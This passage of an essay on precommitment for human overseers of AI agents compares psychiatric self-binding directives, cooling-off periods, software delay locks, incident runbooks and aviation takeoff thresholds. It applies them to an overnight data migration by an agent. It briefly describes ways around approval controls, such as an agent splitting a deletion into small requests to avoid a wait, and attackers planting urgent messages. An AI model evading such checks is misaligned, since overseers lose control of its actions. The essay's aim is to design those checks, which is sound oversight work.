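### Self-binding directives

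The psychiatric version is a self-binding directive, a document in which a person who is well consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment during a later crisis. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) argues for these directives using the case of P, a 48-year-old former electrician in England who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode, he lost his car and everything in his flat. Early in an episode, P refuses treatment and seems to be in control, so he does not meet the threshold for compulsory care, and doctors step in only after the damage is done. When he is well, he asks them to detain him at the first signs, which he lists as fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, and habits such as going travelling and talking about philosophical questions.

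Under the procedure that Gergel and Owen propose, P would draft the directive with his clinician while he has capacity, meaning the ability to make decisions about his treatment. When the signs listed in the directive appear, the team offers him the agreed treatment. If he refuses, they assess his capacity at once, using his list as evidence. They treat him against his will only if they find that he has lost capacity. He may revoke the directive as long as he has capacity.

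Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008, and a new act replaced the original rules in January 2020. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares Dutch law with the law in Germany and England, which have no specific provisions. A Dutch patient must be at least 16 and write the directive in consultation with the treating professional, and an independent physician must assess the patient's capacity. The directive states when compulsory treatment should start, what it should consist of, how long it may last and when it must stop. It must also give a period of validity and a contact person, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025). Before anyone can act on the directive, a second, independent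 psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment.

Gergel and Owen object that the 2008 version appeared to let behaviour alone trigger treatment. In one Dutch example, a woman's directive authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment if she showed two of eight signs, which included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Many healthy people show two of these signs in December. An overseer's rule has the same weakness if it applies whenever the agent "behaves oddly". Under Gergel and Owen's approach, odd behaviour would only prompt a check of the facts, and the overseer's response would depend on the result.

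### What patients and clinicians report

The largest study of patients' views comes from the UK. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people in 2017. Of 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77 percent) thought it was a good idea for a person's advance care plan to stand even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode.

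The researchers also studied the reasons that 565 respondents gave. Of these respondents, 463 (82 percent) endorsed the idea. This share is higher than 77 percent because few undecided respondents gave reasons. Of the 463 supporters, 411 explained that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who already gives staff permission to detain them, wrote that "it gives back the power to me".

Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 26 argued that their thinking is still valid when they are ill. One described manic periods as happy and productive, and doubted that any psychiatrist would believe it. Practical worries were more common among the undecided, 36 of whom raised problems such as a plan going out of date. Only six people in the undecided and opposed groups worried that doctors might enforce a directive before the patient had lost capacity, although that danger has dominated the academic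 debate.

The 77 percent figure is a poor guide to opinion among people with bipolar disorder generally. The response rate was 5.61 percent, and people who care about advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea, and it covered care plans of every kind, including ones much milder than compulsory treatment. The reasons respondents gave are better evidence than the percentage, because many of them knew from experience what they were agreeing to. About a third had been compulsorily detained, with a higher proportion among supporters (36 percent) than opponents (25 percent).

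Such contracts are legal in the Netherlands, where Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert for a study also titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. Most valued the control that a directive gives patients. Some said it can even prevent compulsory care, because reminding patients of what they wrote may persuade them to accept treatment voluntarily.

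Few patients in the Netherlands have a directive. Interviewees blamed professionals' ignorance of the option, the work of drafting one, and some patients' lack of insight into their illness. One patient with a new directive was shocked to learn how long the option had existed. People also disagreed about when a directive applied. One patient's sister, who had witnessed an earlier episode, warned the clinic that things were going wrong. Staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right. Interviewees also feared that nobody was keeping the documents up to date. One directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but the outpatient team took a week to tell the ward that it existed.

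Court authorisation can be slower still. Scholten and colleagues report that it can take more than four weeks, while a crisis can develop within days. Van Melle and colleagues favour having a judge decide within 24 hours. In *Choosing to limit choice*, Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) had already warned that too many detailed rules would undermine the power the law was meant to give patients.

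All seven patients had chosen to have a directive and most of the professionals had helped to write one, so their approval is unsurprising. Interviews also can't show whether directives improve people's health. They are more persuasive about the directives' failures, because the people who reported them wanted the directives to work. An overseer's rule could fail in the same ways. The night shift may not know about it, it may refer to tables that no longer exist, and colleagues may spend the ten minutes arguing about whether it applies.

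### Why the earlier decision should count

The most common answer appeals to capacity. Schaber, in *Consent to Ulysses Contracts*, holds that earlier consent remains valid if and only if the person is not competent to withdraw it. People lack this competence when the reasons for their original consent still apply but they can no longer respond to those reasons. P meets both conditions during a manic episode, because his possessions are still at risk and he can't take the risk seriously. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. This answer doesn't require ranking the two selves, because the later one can't make a competing decision.

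*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes two definitions of a Ulysses contract, only one of which requires incapacity. Claire Henderson and colleagues define it as a request for treatment during a future period of incapacity, while Ryan Spellecy requires only that people suspect they will later be unwilling or unable to follow a course of treatment. An overseer could write a Ulysses contract under Spellecy's definition but not under Henderson's.

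Schaber's test shows why. The overseer refused in the evening because nobody had tested the backup. That reason still applies at 02:10, and the overseer can respond to it. Someone who read "last restore failed" on the phone would immediately understand why the tables should be kept. The danger is that the overseer approves carelessly or without enough information, as Anthropic's testers did, though nobody would call them unfit to make decisions.

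A different answer appeals to lasting values. According to *Binding the Self* (2023), people have authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as their earlier will expresses their lasting values better than their later will does. A competent person can meet this condition. At 02:10 the overseer still cares far more about the customers' records than about an hour of sleep, but may approve the deletion only to get to sleep. Gergel and Owen similarly argue that mania interrupts commitments that P holds before an episode and returns to afterwards.

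In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) doubt that anyone can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. A desire can be impulsive or self-destructive and still be authentic. They suspect that people call a desire inauthentic because they dislike its consequences.

This is a serious problem for a doctor who has to choose between two versions of a patient. It is less serious for the overseer, who would probably give the same answer both times if asked what matters most. The two decisions differ mainly over whether deletion is safe, and a test can settle that. But if the overseer has really come to think that keeping the service running matters more than a few old orders, an appeal to lasting values gives the evening's decision no special authority.

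The later self may also have learned something. *Consent in flux* discusses people who agree, before receiving a brain implant, that doctors may later remove it. After living with the device, a participant may want to keep it. Changing her mind doesn't show that she has become less autonomous, and if she is still competent, her earlier agreement shouldn't automatically override a preference based on experience. Medical advance directives generally don't bind a competent person who has changed their mind.

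The objection limits an overseer's rule but doesn't defeat it. The evening's decision already allowed for the disk filling up, so that is not news of this kind. But if the overseer learns that an intruder is reading the old tables, a possibility the decision did not take into account, the decision has little authority over what happens next. Overseers who record the circumstances they considered along with the rule make it easier for others to tell the two situations apart.

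### Competent people who ask to be bound

Borderline personality disorder is the hard case for the view that the earlier self has authority because the later self lacks the capacity to decide. The disorder involves rapid changes of emotion and, often, self-harm. Lundahl and colleagues describe patients in Sweden who come to an emergency unit and agree to admission only if the hospital detains them, because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. These patients usually understand their condition and can make decisions about treatment when they ask to be detained, and they probably still can when they ask to leave.

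Lundahl and colleagues argue that hospitals should refuse such requests. Detention would override a competent person's wishes and could make the patient "a prisoner of her previous self". Its benefits are also doubtful, since clinical guidelines advise against hospital stays of more than a few days for this group and there is no evidence that admission prevents suicide among them. Taking decisions away from patients may also leave them less able to handle the next crisis. Lundahl and colleagues consider compulsory care justified only when there is good reason to believe both that the patient lacks competence and that the care will help. They concede that nobody knows whether a very short detention, such as one until the next day, does all of this harm.

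The overseer is much more like these patients than like P. Both understand the problem, can reason about it, and foresee a bad decision while remaining competent throughout. If a competent person's present wishes always prevailed, an overseer could never bind themselves against a decision at 02:10.

The conclusion doesn't transfer to overseers, mainly because the restraint is so different. Detention takes away a person's liberty and can involve physical restraint and forced medication, and doctors presume competence to protect people from that. An overseer who can't delete tables overnight can still do almost anything else. The power to delete is also something the company grants so that someone can look after the customers' records, not a personal liberty, and the company can narrow it without finding anyone incompetent.

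The requirement of benefit does apply to an overseer's rule, which needs evidence that it prevents more harm than it causes. The worry about weakening people applies too, because overseers who never make decisions at night may lose the skills that Mitchell and colleagues want to preserve, and may badly handle the first emergency the rules don't cover.

Competence also affects how strong the binding has to be. Gergel and Owen reject comparisons between mania and ordinary weakness of will, such as Elster's example of an academic who brings his wife to a faculty party so that he will drink and flirt less. The academic has conflicting desires but can still listen to reason, whereas P can't during a manic episode. The overseer is much more like the academic, so a reminder of the evening's decision and the reason for it may sometimes be enough, as it was for some Dutch patients.

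### Binding the night shift

In all these cases, people give instructions about themselves, but in companies one person more often binds another. Suppose a manager removes the night shift's right to delete tables at six in the evening, then goes home. When an alert comes in at 02:10, it goes to an engineer who didn't choose the rule and may think it is wrong. Even an overseer who means to bind only themselves can bind colleagues too, by revoking a permission the whole team shares.

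Political theorists know the problem from constitutions, which many writers have compared to a people tying itself to the mast. Elster once found the comparison persuasive, but by 2000 he thought that constitution-makers mostly bind others, including their opponents and people not yet born. In a 2003 article, he also re-examines the traditional claim that precommitment is a calm decision that prevents decisions made in passion. This claim can easily be false in a company, where a manager who bans all deletions the morning after losing a database may be more upset than the engineer who has to live with the ban.

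Kis sets out the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objections to comparing a constitution to Ulysses' order to his crew. Ulysses is one man whose judgment fails for a while and then returns. A later majority that disagrees with a constitution's framers has not lost its reason, because people disagree about politics in good faith, and nothing makes the earlier opinion the community's true one. Judges also have to interpret abstract principles, while Ulysses' crew only had to carry out a definite order. Waldron accepts that a legislature may occasionally panic, but thinks a delay would deal with that.

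The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional precommitment by arguing that it enables people to act. A group can't decide anything until it has settled how it will decide, and it can't function if that procedure is open to challenge every time. Waldron replies that this is only choosing a procedure, since it rules out no particular outcome.

Both have a point about the night shift. Deciding beforehand who may approve a deletion gives the team a power it would otherwise lack, because working that out at the time would use up much of its ten minutes. But Holmes's argument supports a rule about who decides, whereas the manager has banned one of the decisions. The manager and the engineer who wants to delete the tables are two competent people who disagree, rather than clear-headed and confused versions of the same person.

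Kis offers a better defence of the ban. In the story of Ulysses, the same person thinks clearly at one time and not at another, which Kis calls a cognitive asymmetry. An epistemic asymmetry means that one way of deciding is more likely than another to produce the right answer, even if everyone is rational. Voters, for example, have little reason to study a complicated law, because one vote almost never decides the outcome. Elected representatives have more time, better advice and more influence. A people can therefore have good reason to leave legislation to representatives without thinking itself irrational. People who disagree about a particular law may still agree on this, because the evidence about the procedure doesn't depend on who is right about the law.

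The manager and the engineer could reach the same kind of agreement. They may disagree about these tables and still accept that a decision made in the morning, by two people who have seen the result of a restore, is more likely to be right than one made in ten minutes from a phone. The ban then doesn't depend on any claim about the engineer's state of mind. But if the engineer is the company's best database specialist and the manager has never restored a backup, the engineer's judgment may be the more reliable one, in which case the ban rests only on the manager's rank.

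Kis also requires a means of control. Ulysses controls his crew by giving exact orders beforehand. Citizens can't give exact orders to representatives who are supposed to use their own judgment, so they control them afterwards by voting them out. Legislators who disagree with a constitutional court can try to amend the constitution, which Kis thinks should be difficult but possible. For the night shift, this suggests that the engineers should be able to get the rule changed at a regular review, and that the manager should have to answer for what happened under it.

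A company may be tempted to avoid these obligations by having overseers sign the rule themselves. In all three countries that Scholten and colleagues studied, patients, relatives and professionals worried that clinicians or family members might pressure a person writing a directive. The researchers suggest including a neutral party. If a manager drafts the commitment and waits for an overseer to sign it, the overseer has not really bound themselves, so the manager still owes them a justification and a way to object.

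### The standard for a competent overseer

Since the overseer at 02:10 is competent, the case for disregarding their approval has to rest on a foreseeable error. An overseer's rule therefore needs evidence about a kind of decision, for instance that people on this team often approve deletions at night without checking the backup. The company can collect that evidence by planting test requests, and it doesn't need a finding about the overseer's state of mind on the day, which a directive like P's would require.

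Foreseeable error also justifies a narrower restraint than incapacity would. A person who lacks the capacity to decide about treatment may need someone else to make all their treatment decisions until they regain it. But an overseer who can't judge a deletion when working from a phone may still be able to decide whether to pause the copying or wake a colleague, so the rule should leave those choices to the overseer.

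The psychiatric model's rules on revocation need the most change. Gergel and Owen let anyone with capacity cancel a directive, which protects patients from wrongful treatment. Overseers have capacity all night, so the same rule would let them cancel any commitment at the moment it was meant to hold. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter principle, under which people can't revoke a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Gloeckler and colleagues report that Dutch law lets people revoke or change a directive only under the conditions that applied when they made it. An overseer who set the rule after testing the backup with a colleague could adopt the Dutch approach and lift the rule only after testing the backup with a colleague again. They could do that at nine in the morning, but hardly in the ten minutes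 after 02:10.

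## Cooling-off rules and enforced delay

If an overseer can't decide safely at 02:10, a cooling-off rule can move the decision to a better hour. Such rules come in two designs. A wait delays the effect of an approval for a fixed time, during which people can withdraw it. This suits an action that can be late without serious harm. An undo period lets the action happen at once and gives people a fixed time to reverse it, so it suits an action that they can really reverse.

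An email to every customer can usually wait an hour, but nobody can unsend it. A faulty setting that blocks customers' payments needs changing at once, but the overseer can easily reverse the change. Deleting the old tables to free disk space is harder to handle. The database team could make the deletion reversible by moving the tables out of the service's reach and erasing them a week later, but they would still take up disk space during that week. The overseer therefore needs a wait, and some way to keep the disk from filling until it ends.

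### What can change during a wait

A delay may improve a decision because a strong feeling fades, because news arrives, because other people have time to object, or because a false claim of urgency loses its force. All four could apply to an approval. At 02:10 the overseer probably wants most to go back to sleep, and that wish will have passed by nine. A test restore can run overnight and produce a result. Colleagues can read the request when they arrive. If nobody can delete anything before morning, an attacker gains little by planting a message that demands an answer within ten minutes.

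The urgency in the migration is real, but the agent's own copying causes it, and it mostly disappears when the copying stops.

These effects take different amounts of time. Irritation may pass in ten minutes, a restore may take an hour, and a colleague's objection depends on when the colleague is available. An overseer should therefore set the length of a wait by what has to happen during it. Most of the research is about mood, but the case for waiting is strongest when a test will finish during the wait, because that benefit doesn't depend on the overseer's mood.

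### Handgun waiting periods

Some American laws make people wait between starting to buy a handgun and receiving it. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compares states that introduced a wait with states that had none, using changes in state law from 1970 to 2014. Waiting periods were associated with about 17 percent fewer gun homicides, or roughly 36 fewer a year per state. The study also found up to 11 percent fewer gun suicides, according to MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017).

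States that choose to introduce a wait may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers also studied the Brady law, a federal law that imposed a temporary wait on some states in 1994. *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017) reports that gun homicides again fell by 17 percent on average, and gun suicides by about 6 percent. The similar result for homicides makes it more likely that the waits caused the fall. But the Brady law also required background checks, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the delay.

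Luca and colleagues point out that these laws did not change who could own a gun. A buyer who still wanted the gun after the wait could have it. This is encouraging for overseers because it suggests that a wait can prevent some irreversible acts without taking away anyone's authority to decide. But we can't tell from death rates why the waits worked. Some buyers may have calmed down, while others may have listened to a relative or never gone back to the shop. If the laws work mainly by letting anger fade, they are weak evidence that waits would improve approvals, because an overseer who carelessly approves a deletion is not in a rage.

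### Ultimatum games

Experiments with the ultimatum game come closer to isolating the effect of time. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, yet people often reject low offers, partly out of anger.

In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2011), a delay of about ten minutes reversed most rejections of low offers. According to the 2010 working paper, the 168 participants were students in Maastricht who played in pairs for 10 euros. In one condition, responders answered as soon as they saw the offer. In the other, they filled in a questionnaire before answering. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of 1 euro and 16 percent accepted 2 euros. With it, 66 percent accepted 1 euro and 75 percent accepted 2 euros. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 42 responders, and only some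 of them received offers that low.

A longer delay had much less effect in a larger experiment. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 people. Responders gave an answer, learned only then that they could revise it, and received an email 24 hours later asking for their final decision. When players divided cash, rejections of the unfair offer (2 out of 10) fell from 42.6 to 39.4 percent, which could easily be chance. When they divided lottery tickets for 500-euro prizes, rejections fell from 27.7 to 20.5 percent, a statistically significant drop. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people feel that a lot is at stake.

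The difference may also be partly because Grimm and Mengel's responders waited before giving any answer, while those in the online experiment had already given one before the delay. Of the 206 people who received the unfair offer online, 177 (86 percent) kept their first answer, counting the few who never came back as unchanged. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves. The two experiments also differed in setting and length of delay, so the comparison is only suggestive.

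If the order does matter, the usual way of adding a wait to an approval prompt, which is to ask for approval and then for confirmation later, is the weaker one. An overseer who taps "approve" at 02:10 and confirms at 09:00 is in the same position as the online responders. It would be better for the system to hold the request overnight and first ask at 09:00, with the result of the test restore beside the question.

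Delay changes some decisions but not others. *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (Neo, Yu and colleagues, 2013) also found fewer rejections in the ultimatum game after a delay, but no effect in an investment game, where the second player decides how far to repay the first one's trust. In a follow-up, people reported more satisfaction after a delay, but more satisfied people were more likely to reject offers, which complicates the explanation that delay reduces rejections by letting anger fade.

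All these experiments measured whether people turn down money in response to an insult. None of them posed a technical question with a right answer, and an overseer can't find out whether a backup works just by waiting overnight.

### Rights to cancel

Consumer law relies heavily on periods in which buyers can cancel a purchase. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes, where a salesperson may have pressed them into a hasty decision. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses covered by such rules and found that few buyers cancel.

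The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. Most buyers may be content, and sellers may behave better because a buyer could cancel. But some people who regret a purchase probably fail to cancel because they never read the notice, put off the paperwork or would rather not admit a mistake. An undo period helps only if somebody notices the problem and acts before the period ends.

A one-week undo period on a deletion would not help if a gap in the copied data were found only in the second week. The undo period should therefore last longer than errors normally take to surface, and the overseer should schedule a comparison of the old and new tables during it. When a request must wait before it takes effect, the overseer can make the safer result the default by having the request lapse unless someone confirms it.

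### Waits and locks in software

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Temporal Patterns*, a set of proposed controls for AI agents, includes a waiting period before risky actions. The system lists the action as pending and notifies the people concerned, who can cancel it. When the wait ends, the action still needs a final confirmation. The suggested waits are 24 hours for deleting data or changing permissions, 4 hours for large transactions and 15 minutes for minor updates.

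The proposal also addresses ways around the rule. If an agent makes several small requests that add up to a large change, such as deleting the old tables one at a time, the longer wait applies to the whole series. The system also flags anyone who marks more than half of their requests as urgent, and applies extra scrutiny to requests that arrive just before a deadline. The request at 02:10 would receive this scrutiny even if the agent has been honest. These ideas are sensible, but the framework includes no evidence of how well they work.

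Widely used products already have delays, and they differ in what happens if nobody does anything. GitHub, a service where programmers store and release code, lets a team set a wait timer of up to 30 days on a deployment. The deployment then goes ahead unless someone has cancelled it or another rule blocks it. By default, administrators can skip the timer. If a team sets a one-hour timer at night and nobody is awake to cancel, the timer only postpones the deployment by an hour.

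Amazon's cloud service delays the deletion of encryption keys by 7 to 30 days. The key stops working immediately, so any program that still needs it fails while the owner can still cancel the deletion. An overseer could do the same with the old tables by blocking all access to them for a week before deleting them. Any part of the service that still relies on them would then fail while the records still exist.

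Amazon's backup service applies a delay to the precommitment itself. A customer can lock a backup vault so that nobody can delete its backups before a set date. In the stricter of two modes, the customer chooses a grace period of at least three days, during which people with the right permission can change or remove the lock. After that, nobody can, not even the account's owner or Amazon. Someone who types 3,650 days instead of 365 must correct the mistake within the grace period or pay to store those backups for ten years.

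| Delay | Length | What people can do meanwhile | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation Risk Framework, deleting data | 24 hours | Cancel the deletion | Nothing happens |
| GitHub wait timer | Up to 30 days | Cancel the deployment | The deployment goes ahead |
| Amazon key deletion | 7 to 30 days | Cancel the deletion | The key disappears for good |
| Amazon backup lock, strict mode | 3 days or more | Change or remove the lock | The lock becomes permanent |

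If the overseer locks the vault at six in the evening on the night of the migration, anyone with the right permission can still remove the lock at 02:10 because the grace period has not ended. For the lock to be unbreakable that night, the overseer would have to set it at least three days earlier. The lock also preserves a backup even if it is broken, so the test restore should come before the grace period ends.

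### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic adopted a waiting period in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, eventually without people intervening in or understanding the process. Amodei thinks companies need to slow AI development, but that pausing it is neither feasible nor desirable.

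*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's wait is an experiment and may grow longer. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the period.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, six such waits would delay that point by 84 days, and only if no progress accumulates during them. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and argues that a company on course to cause a catastrophe should delay it unconditionally.

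Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a more favourable assessment on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, keeping the 14-day wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland calls the shorter wait "non-negligible" and good practice for longer waits, which the group would prefer.

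Lifland's comparison with another of Anthropic's measures shows how much the placement of a delay matters. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but this is modeled as delaying dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Similarly, a required wait before deleting tables achieves little if the agent can free space by deleting backups instead.

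Häggström and Lifland both judge Anthropic's 14-day wait by how much time it adds. Its value as a cooling-off rule also depends on what Anthropic does during the wait. If testers examine the model in that time, and a bad result extends the wait, people will know more at the end than at the start. But the commitment that Häggström quotes sets only the length of the wait and doesn't require the model to pass a test. It is also soft binding, since Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and can end the experiment, and AI developers have revised safety promises before.

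### Delete in the morning, stop at once

On the night of the migration, there should be an enforced wait before the deletion but not before a stop. A mistaken deletion may destroy the only complete set of records, whereas the overseer can recover from a mistaken stop by restarting the copying and finishing some hours late.

Suppose, to illustrate the effect of delaying a stop, that the disk has 20 gigabytes free at 02:10. The copying uses 1.95 gigabytes a minute, 39 times the 0.05 gigabytes used by customers' new records, so the disk will be full in ten minutes. If the copying stops at once, the space will last 400 minutes, until 08:50. If the system makes the overseer wait five minutes before a stop takes effect, only 10 gigabytes will remain at 02:15, and the disk will be full by 05:35.

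Even stopping immediately is not enough in this example, because the disk fills ten minutes before colleagues arrive at nine. If the copying had stopped at 02:08, with 24 gigabytes free, the space would have lasted until 10:08. Delaying the deletion therefore works only if the run stops while there is still enough space for the whole delay. The overseer can calculate in the evening that customers' records will need 23.5 gigabytes from 02:10 to 10:00.

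The illustrative figures in the earlier calculation give a rough estimate of what the wait on the deletion is worth. Live review had a value of −0.78 units per request, and approving only after a successful restore had a value of 0.78. If a wait gives the overseer time to run the restore and follow that rule, it is worth having as long as the delay itself loses less than about 1.56 units per request. If the overseer comes back in the morning and judges exactly as before, the value is −0.78 minus whatever the delay loses.

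The overseer should delay restarting the copying, as with deletion, until somebody has found more space, because restarting begins to fill the disk again. Rule changes can follow the same pattern, with those that give the agent more power taking effect the next morning and those that take power away taking effect immediately. Any team member could then be allowed to stop the run, since a mistaken stop does little harm, but only a few people could restart it.

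However, calling an action a stop doesn't make it safe. Stopping the nightly backup removes a protection, so a request to stop it should wait, as a deletion request would. Stopping the migration should also allow a few seconds to finish or cancel the current batch. Whether an action has to wait should depend on whether it leaves the overseer able to choose again in the morning.

### When waiting makes things worse

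An enforced delay can protect an attacker. If an intruder is copying customer records, a 24-hour wait on permission changes would give the intruder another day of access before the overseer could revoke it. A deployment timer likewise delays security fixes for as long as faulty updates. A delay rule can exempt urgent protective changes, but an attacker may then disguise a harmful request as one.

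An approval can also go out of date during the delay. Suppose that at 02:10 the overseer approves deleting the old database tables at 10:00. At 07:00 the database team finds a fault in the new tables and switches back to the old ones. At 10:00 the system deletes the tables that customers are using. To prevent this, the system needs to check the conditions again just before it acts, including whether anything has written to the old tables since the approval.

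If overseers delay every action, requests will pile up overnight. Reviewing thirty of them in the morning would recreate the fatigue that the delay was meant to avoid, and Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. It is better to delay only the few irreversible actions.

The most common failure is that nothing happens during the wait. Nobody runs the restore, colleagues assume someone else has looked at the request, and the overseer rereads the same two sentences at 9:00 and approves it. Being rested may help a little, but the overseer still doesn't know whether the backup works. The evening's rule can prevent this by starting the test restore automatically when a deletion request is pending, and by letting the request lapse at 10:00 if the restore has not succeeded.

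## Incident runbooks and thresholds set beforehand

A wait on the deletion settles only one of the overseer's decisions at 02:10. Somebody still has to stop the copying, cut off the agent's access, save a record of what it did and decide when it may start again. Overseers can settle as much of this as possible in advance with a runbook, a written procedure that sets out who does what, and in which order, for a given kind of incident. Engineers who run online services often attach a runbook to each alarm so that whoever the alarm wakes can open it at once.

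A runbook is a precommitment rather than just a plan when software carries out a step automatically or when skipping a step requires a colleague's agreement.

### What a runbook fixes

The most widely used official advice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) recommends declaring an incident when events meet criteria that the organisation has already defined. Meeting these criteria triggers the runbook.

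When an incident involves an agent, it is safer to define the runbook's trigger by the state of the system, such as the amount of free disk space, than by signs of wrongdoing. Nelson and colleagues use a legal definition under which an incident endangers data or systems "without lawful authority", or violates a law or security policy. An agent that deletes the old tables with the overseer's approval may not meet this definition. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a security vendor's article, notes that agent incidents often have no attacker. A team that waits for signs of wrongdoing could therefore leave the runbook unopened while the disk fills up.

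The runbook then gives a first action, which should limit the damage without requiring anyone to understand its cause. Nelson and colleagues suggest letting software perform some of these actions automatically, as long as staff can also perform them by hand.

The runbook also names who may decide on a shutdown. Nelson and colleagues say the organisation's policy should state which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, because senior managers sometimes keep that power for critical services. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition, includes a sample chart of responsibilities for taking an AI model offline. An incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer carries it out, and the legal department is consulted. Consulting lawyers at that point would be a mistake in the migration, where finding one at 02:10 could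 easily take longer than ten minutes, so the company should get legal advice while writing the runbook.

A runbook also specifies which evidence to preserve. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, ordinary incident procedures are designed for evidence in familiar places such as system logs and disk images. A database log would show that an agent asked to delete a table, but not what it had read beforehand. According to the consultancy RockCyber, CoSAI wants companies to record four things before anything goes wrong: prompts, the model's activity, the tools it runs and changes to its memory.

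A runbook should also state when to call for help and when normal work may resume. In the migration, the overseer might have to wake a database engineer if free space is still falling five minutes after the stop. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking that restored systems are correct before putting them back online, and declaring the incident over only when it meets set criteria.

Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation, and advise starting with the most common incidents and with important tasks that people may need to do urgently. They also say that whether to restore service quickly or investigate thoroughly depends on the incident. The overseer's runbook can't specify in advance why the agent misjudged the space it needed, or whether the company should buy a larger disk or abandon the new layout. Those answers depend on what the team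 finds, and can wait until daytime once the copying has stopped.

### A speed calculated before takeoff

On every flight, airline crews set a threshold speed, called V1, before the aircraft starts to roll. V1 is the highest speed at which a crew can begin to reject a takeoff and still stop on the runway, and the aircraft can also take off safely from that speed if an engine fails. It depends on the runway's length, the wind, and the aircraft's weight, thrust, lift and brakes, according to Vibrationdata's *Aircraft Aborted Takeoffs*.

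A simplified calculation shows why the threshold is so sharp. If an aircraft accelerates at a rate a and brakes at a rate b, then reaching speed v and stopping again takes a distance of

D = v²/2a + v²/2b.

Suppose an aircraft accelerates at a = 2 metres per second squared and brakes at b = 3 metres per second squared, on a runway 2,050 metres long. If the crew brakes at 70 metres per second (136 knots), the aircraft needs 2,042 metres in total and stops just before the end. If the crew brakes three seconds later, at 76 metres per second, the aircraft needs 2,407 metres and leaves the runway at about 90 knots. Real calculations also allow for factors such as the crew's reaction time.

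The crew doesn't reconsider above V1 because the aircraft uses up runway while they think. In *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, a study for the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, Van Es (2010) notes that an aircraft typically gains 9 to 18 knots during three seconds of assessment. The pilot who is not flying calls out V1, and if the other pilot has not begun stopping by then, the crew continues the takeoff unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

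Many airlines also allow fewer reasons for stopping as the aircraft speeds up. Below about 80 or 100 knots, the crew rejects the takeoff for any fault. From there to V1, the crew stops only for an engine failure or a problem with handling the aircraft. Most modern aircraft also suppress many warnings from roughly 80 knots until they reach 1,500 feet, so that the crew isn't tempted to stop for a minor fault. This is a practical use of ignorance, the technique on Elster's list that seemed hardest to apply to oversight.

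### What happens when crews stop late

Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began rejecting the takeoff after V1. In 90 percent of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. This figure overstates the danger of a late rejection because the sample leaves out late rejections that ended uneventfully.

Before 1994, 51 percent of decisions to reject a takeoff were wrong in hindsight, 33 percent were right, and the rest were unclear. From 1994 on, 44 percent were wrong and 32 percent were right. Most of the pilots thought at the time that they were doing the right thing. During one takeoff from Frankfurt, a tyre failed, and the captain felt vibration worse than any he had known and concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely. The aircraft stopped on the remaining runway, but van Es lists tyre trouble among the most common reasons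 for rejecting takeoffs that should have continued.

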